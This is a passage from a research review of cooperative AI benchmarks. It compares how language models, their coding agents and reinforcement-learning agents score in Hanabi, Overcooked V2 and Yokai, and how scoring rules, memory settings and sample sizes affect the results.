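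Newer models are not better at every coordination problem, however. When Hayler and colleagues tested three recent models as Alice in Cat and Dog, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier in only 6% to 11% of cases, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 removed it in 74% of cases with high reasoning effort but never with low effort. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option almost every time.

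Part of the difference comes from the games themselves. Hanabi clues have a built-in meaning, unlike the light in Cat and Dog, and level-1 off-belief agents from different training runs average almost 21 points together by taking clues literally. Programs written by Astra and Fable average about 19.5 without supplied conventions. An agent can reach such a score without predicting a stranger's conventions, so these results do not show that the newer models have overcome the weakness that Cat and Dog exposes. Chirra and colleagues did not test their coding agents on Cat and Dog.

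Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. Language models learn from large amounts of text, which may include Hanabi strategy guides, whereas the PPO and off-belief agents start with no such knowledge. Chirra and colleagues asked four models twelve questions about H-Group's Level 1 conventions and gave them twelve examples to work through. In one example, the stacks are at red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and a partner points out a single 4 as a card to play. The correct answer is that the card must be red, green or blue. Another language model graded the answers.

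| Model | Recalling the conventions | Applying them to examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 75% |

All four models had evidently learned the conventions before anyone supplied them. This may explain why Astra's and Fable's programs scored 12 to 15 points with the Will-Hanabi bot even without the H-Group material, while off-belief agents scored about 5. Sol recalled the conventions almost as well as the other models but was much worse at applying them, and its programs scored only 7.42 with the bot. Sol's result is consistent with that explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

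Chirra and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain all their results. Their best evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's six kitchen layouts or describe their coordination problems, but its programs still cooperated across runs better than the trained agents did. This makes it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions to that benchmark. The result is weaker evidence about Hanabi, where the same model had clearly learned the relevant conventions.

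Prior knowledge is a smaller concern for the coding agents that received the H-Group material, since having the rules made their programs score much higher. But a model may follow a description more easily if it has already seen many discussions of the same system. Researchers could test this by inventing a new set of conventions, giving it to the coding agents and pairing their programs with a bot that follows it.

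## What does a high Hanabi score leave untested?

A high Hanabi score shows that a team played well together under one set of rules. It rarely shows whether an agent can learn about its partner as they play, because few researchers test that. The score also depends on how researchers count lost games and how much information the software tracks for the players. The methods that do best in Hanabi can do worse than others in different cooperative games.

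### Learning about a partner

Bard and colleagues wanted agents to study ten recorded games of their future teammates before joining them. They also considered a harder version, in which the agent would play ten warm-up games with the team. In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) knew of no published agent that used the recordings, and most researchers since have tested fixed policies with new partners. The human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released are only a partial substitute, because they show an agent how people play in general rather than how its next partner plays.

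Canaan and colleagues built an agent that tries to work out what kind of partner it has. To get varied partners, they generated simple programs, each with a list of 15 rules chosen from a set of 135. One rule might be to play any card with more than a 60% chance of fitting, and another to discard the oldest card. Each program follows the first rule in its list that applies.

A search method called MAP-Elites tried a million Hanabi-playing programs and sorted them by two measures: how often a program gives a clue when it has a token, and how much it knows about the cards it plays. Dividing each measure into 20 intervals makes a grid of 400 cells, and the search kept the best program it found for each cell. Three separate searches each filled 310 or 311 cells. The programs averaged about 10 points in self-play under the lenient score, and the best scored just over 20.

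For each cell, the researchers found the program that played best with the cell's occupant. They then compared three ways of choosing how to play, with 1,000 games for each partner:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | knows the partner's cell and uses the best response to it | 12.99 |
| Generalist | always uses the program with the best average across all partners | 12.25 |
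| Adaptive | estimates the partner's cell from its play and uses the best response to that cell | 10.37 |

Knowing the partner's type raised the score by 0.7 points, but trying to infer it lowered the score by almost two. The adaptive agent kept its records from game to game, so it had plenty of evidence. Its estimates were still off by an average of 0.11 for how often the partner gave clues and 0.27 for how much the partner knew, which are about two and five times the width of a cell (0.05).

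Canaan and colleagues suspect the partners behaved differently in the test. The grid describes how each program plays with a copy of itself, but how much a player knows about its cards depends on who gives the clues. The adaptive agent changed the behaviour it was trying to measure, so watching for longer would not have corrected the error. Canaan and colleagues suggest an agent could instead try several styles of play and see how the partner responds to each.

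Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, took a different approach and let agents continue training with a new partner. They tested ordinary Q-learning agents, Other-Play agents and an off-belief agent, each with five partners whose policies stayed fixed. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points an agent misses while it adapts:

R(T) = T × C* − E[C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T].

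Here C₁ is the score in the first game, T is the number of games, and C* is the best attainable score, set at 25. The choice of T can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent scores 10 in every game, while another scores 4 in each of the first 20 games and 18 in each game after that. The first agent has the lower regret after 20 games (300 against 420), but the second has the lower regret after 100 games (980 against 1,500).

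In the experiment, an independent Q-learning agent and the off-belief agent started at about the same score with the most varied partners. The Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 games, but the off-belief agent had overtaken it by 200,000. All the methods needed millions of games to adapt well. Some of this slowness came from training settings, since running fewer games in parallel helped, but even careful tuning did not bring the number below thousands. Nekoei and colleagues picked one agent at random to represent each method, so small differences between methods mean little. Even so, all the methods adapted too slowly for human partners, none of whom would play even a thousand games while an agent adjusted.

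More recent work tries to avoid retraining by using in-context learning, in which a network receives a record of recent play as part of its input and can change its behaviour without changing its weights. *CooT* (2025) tested this in the cooking game Overcooked. After a change of partner, the agent needed two to six episodes to recover the return it normally got with the new partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that the scores of the models it tested stayed flat over repeated play, even when the models could see their teammates' actions. Networks of this kind can evidently learn to adapt, but they don't do so automatically. Many of an Overcooked partner's habits are also easy to see, such as standing still or avoiding the dishes, whereas a Hanabi convention may depend on cards the agent can't see.

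### Strict and lenient scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose Team A finishes 60% of its games with 24 points and loses its third life with 15 cards on the stacks in the other 40%. Team B plays cautiously and always finishes with 18 points.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient score | 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 15 = 20.4 | 18 |
| Strict score | 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 0 = 14.4 | 18 |

Team A leads by 2.4 points under one rule and trails by 3.6 under the other. A team's averages under the two rules differ by the share of games it loses multiplied by the average number of points it has when it loses. The human pairs on hanab.live averaged 18.5 under one rule and 20.3 under the other, and seem to have lost about a fifth of their games, which implies that they had about nine points on average when they lost.

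How lost games are scored matters most with unfamiliar partners, because those teams misplay often. Canaan and colleagues' generalist averaged about 12 with varied partners, while Bard and colleagues' learned agents averaged 1.0 in cross-play. These averages don't show that simple rules cooperate twelve times as well, because the partners differed and only Bard and colleagues scored lost games as zero.

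A mismatch in scoring rules is sometimes harmless. Chirra and colleagues compare their coding agents' best self-play average under strict scoring, 21.93, with earlier language models' results of 17.5 and 13.33 under lenient scoring. Lenient scoring favoured the earlier models, so the coding agents did score higher, though the exact margin means little.

### What the software remembers

Suppose a player learns that their second and fourth cards are 3s, then plays the second and draws a replacement on the right. The remaining 3 is now in third position. The first, second and fourth cards are not 3s, and the new fifth card could be anything. A person playing at a table has to remember all this through several more clues, along with what their partner has heard.

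The standard Hanabi software keeps this record for both hands, so an agent can't forget a clue.

A near-perfect score under these conditions is poor evidence of memory, because Fan and Farina's agents did almost as well without access to earlier turns. Language models, however, lost points when they had to keep their own notes.

### Small samples and small decks

One bad game can noticeably change a ten-game average. Ramesh and colleagues report an average of 12.2 for Grok-3-mini with their simplest prompt in a five-player test. One of the ten games ended early with 3 points, and without it the average is 13.2.

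Strict scoring makes the problem worse. If a team scores 24 in 80% of its games and zero in the rest, its average over ten games has a standard error of about 3 points, which is enough to hide most of the differences between the language models in that study. Over 1,000 games, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

Playing more games can't make up for having too few training runs. Chirra and colleagues played 1,024 games for each pairing of independent PPO agents, but their average cross-play score of 15.63 still has a standard error of 2.13 because they had only four agents and some pairs scored far higher than others.

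Many researchers save computing time by using a smaller deck, which can make coordination look either easier or harder. The smaller game is easier in that two teams are more likely to choose the same code by chance. If a code gives every colour its own meaning, two teams that choose their codes at random will agree one time in 120 with five colours and one time in six with three.

The version that Hayler and colleagues used has three colours but only one life. Suppose a team makes ten plays, each with a 10% chance of failing. It survives all ten 35% of the time with one life, and 93% of the time with the usual three. One or two misunderstandings that a team with three lives would survive can therefore look like a complete failure to coordinate.

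Small decks are still useful for finding effects to check in the full game. For example, a high entropy bonus helped in both.

### Overcooked V2 can require a new code during play

Hanabi also leaves out some common problems of cooperation. Players take turns, so they never have to settle who goes first. Hayler and colleagues include a narrow-tunnel game to test this kind of tie-breaking, which they say has caused trouble for self-driving cars. Clues are always true, so an agent can fall back on their literal content. Everyone knows the rules and shares the score, so nobody has to work out what a partner wants or whether it is lying.

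Overcooked, the other popular test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, is closer to ordinary physical work than Hanabi is. Two cooks move around a kitchen, prepare dishes and earn a shared reward for each delivery. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents often failed with new partners in Overcooked because the partner's movements led to positions the agents had never seen in training.

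To test whether unfamiliar positions lower cross-play scores, researchers collected positions from games between separately trained agents, then trained each agent with its own copy from those starting points. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on conventions. In the hardest kitchen, the average cross-play score still rose from 59 to 140. Unfamiliar positions could also explain some of the drop in cross-play scores in Hanabi, which researchers usually attribute to conflicting conventions.

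Gessler and colleagues designed Overcooked V2 so that experience of more positions would not be enough. The cooks can see only nearby parts of the kitchen, and some layouts show the recipe to just one of them. There are three kinds of layout:

- In *grounded coordination*, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe but costs the team points.
- In *test-time protocol formation*, there is no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivery was correct.
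- In *demo cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback, so a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

In the layouts with feedback but no button, a fixed code won't work with strangers. Suppose there are two recipes, and the informed cook puts a plate on the left counter for one and on the right for the other. The first time, its partner can only guess what "left" means. The result of the delivery shows whether the guess was right, and they can use the code for the rest of the game.

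The table gives average scores in the six layouts. The first column of scores is for ordinary self-play agents playing with copies of themselves, and the others are for agents from separate runs playing together. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

| Layout | Self-play agents, own copies | Self-play agents | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play | GPT-6 Astra's programs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
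|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |

Other-Play, which greatly improved cross-play in Hanabi, helps in most of these layouts but still scores about zero in four of them. Gessler and colleagues did not test off-belief learning, but they expected it to use the button well and to struggle in the test-time layouts, because the only signals there are arbitrary.

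The coding agents solve most of what the trained agents could not. Their scores in the test-time layouts suggest that the programs settle on a convention as they play, and Chirra and colleagues found code that detects when a convention has failed and tries another. But programs written by the same model might instead score well because they start with the same arbitrary convention. Programs written by different models also cooperated well, which makes this less likely, though separate models can share defaults such as alphabetical order. A more direct test would pair each program with a partner written to use the opposite convention.

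Results varied by model. In the wide test-time layout, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 when paired with copies of themselves but only 120 when paired with programs from other runs.

### Yokai tests whether a team knows when to stop

In Yokai, players try to group face-down cards by colour, and nobody ever sees the whole board. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places one that is already face up. Hint cards often show several colours, and a player may put one on a card whose colour it doesn't show.

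Players can end the game whenever they believe the groups are complete. If they are right, each hint card still face down earns 5 points, each one revealed but not placed earns 2, and each one placed correctly earns 1. Every hint the team uses therefore lowers its possible score, but the team loses if it stops before the groups are complete. The best moment to stop depends on what each player can infer from the others' moves.

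In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that do well across training runs in Hanabi. The table combines their results with those of Chirra and colleagues for two players and nine cards. Unlike the perfect-memory setting, the imperfect-memory setting requires players to remember the colours they have seen.

| Method | Perfect memory: self-play | Perfect memory: between runs | Imperfect memory: self-play | Imperfect memory: between runs |
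|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | – | – |
| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | – | – |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Off-belief learning is among the best methods for cooperation between agents from separate training runs in Hanabi, well ahead of Other-Play, but in Yokai it scores two points lower than Other-Play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that progress on one benchmark may not carry over to another. But part of the difficulty has little to do with partners, since off-belief agents don't play Yokai very well even with copies of themselves. Yokai has between about 1,000 and 3,000 possible actions, compared with 20 in two-player Hanabi. High-entropy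 PPO's result is too uncertain to rank it below Other-Play.

Without the supplied memory, Other-Play's self-play score falls from 6.6 to zero, so those agents never learned the game. The best coding agents do almost as well without the supplied memory as with it. They also beat the human average of 5.7 in the imperfect-memory game, but that average comes from only 25 games and has a standard error of 0.5. Fable's lead over the human average is probably real, but Astra's is small enough to be due to chance.

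### Does skill at Hanabi carry over?

A network trained on Hanabi usually can't play anything else, because its inputs and actions are specific to that game. Researchers can instead test whether its training method works in other games. Methods ranked differently in Yokai than in Hanabi, and Other-Play's scores in Overcooked V2 show that a method can greatly improve results in Hanabi but help little in another game.

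Language models allow a more direct test of whether Hanabi training helps with other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on ratings of Hanabi moves, then tested it on other tasks. It improved by 11 percentage points on a cooperative guessing game and by 6.4 points on EventQA, a test of reasoning about time. On an instruction-following test, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts rose by 1.7 points. Its results in competition mathematics did not change.

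The gain on the guessing game is the best evidence that cooperative skill transferred. The other gains came on tasks without a partner, so at least part of what the model learned was probably more general, such as how to keep track of a long text.

Hanabi scores also give little indication of which language models will cooperate well in other games. Without supplied conventions, the programs by Sol, Opus 5, Astra and Fable averaged between 18.7 and 19.5 across runs in Hanabi. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, the same four models ranged from 4.7 to 7.3. These programs do worse than trained agents in Hanabi but better in Yokai and Overcooked V2.

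### Reasons to keep Hanabi

Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that near-perfect scores between agents from separate training runs limit what researchers can learn about new methods from Hanabi. This is true of that test, but even Chirra and colleagues' best agents average just under 22 when paired with the human proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot. Fast adaptation to a partner is also far from solved.

Hanabi's exact rules allow measurements that would be difficult in a kitchen simulation, such as the convention gap, Fukushima and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual misplays. Using the same measure, Fukushima and Puphal found that people and off-belief agents both rely on conventions most in the middle of the game, but people also use them earlier and later than the agents do.

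Hanabi takes little compute to simulate and has a known maximum score. Its speed is no longer much of an advantage, since the Yokai software can run more than 500,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. Training strong Hanabi agents also still takes a lot of compute, as Gessler and colleagues point out.

Hanabi is hard to replace for studying human play because researchers have a large record of human games and a written system of conventions. Overcooked V2 and Yokai are too new to have anything similar.
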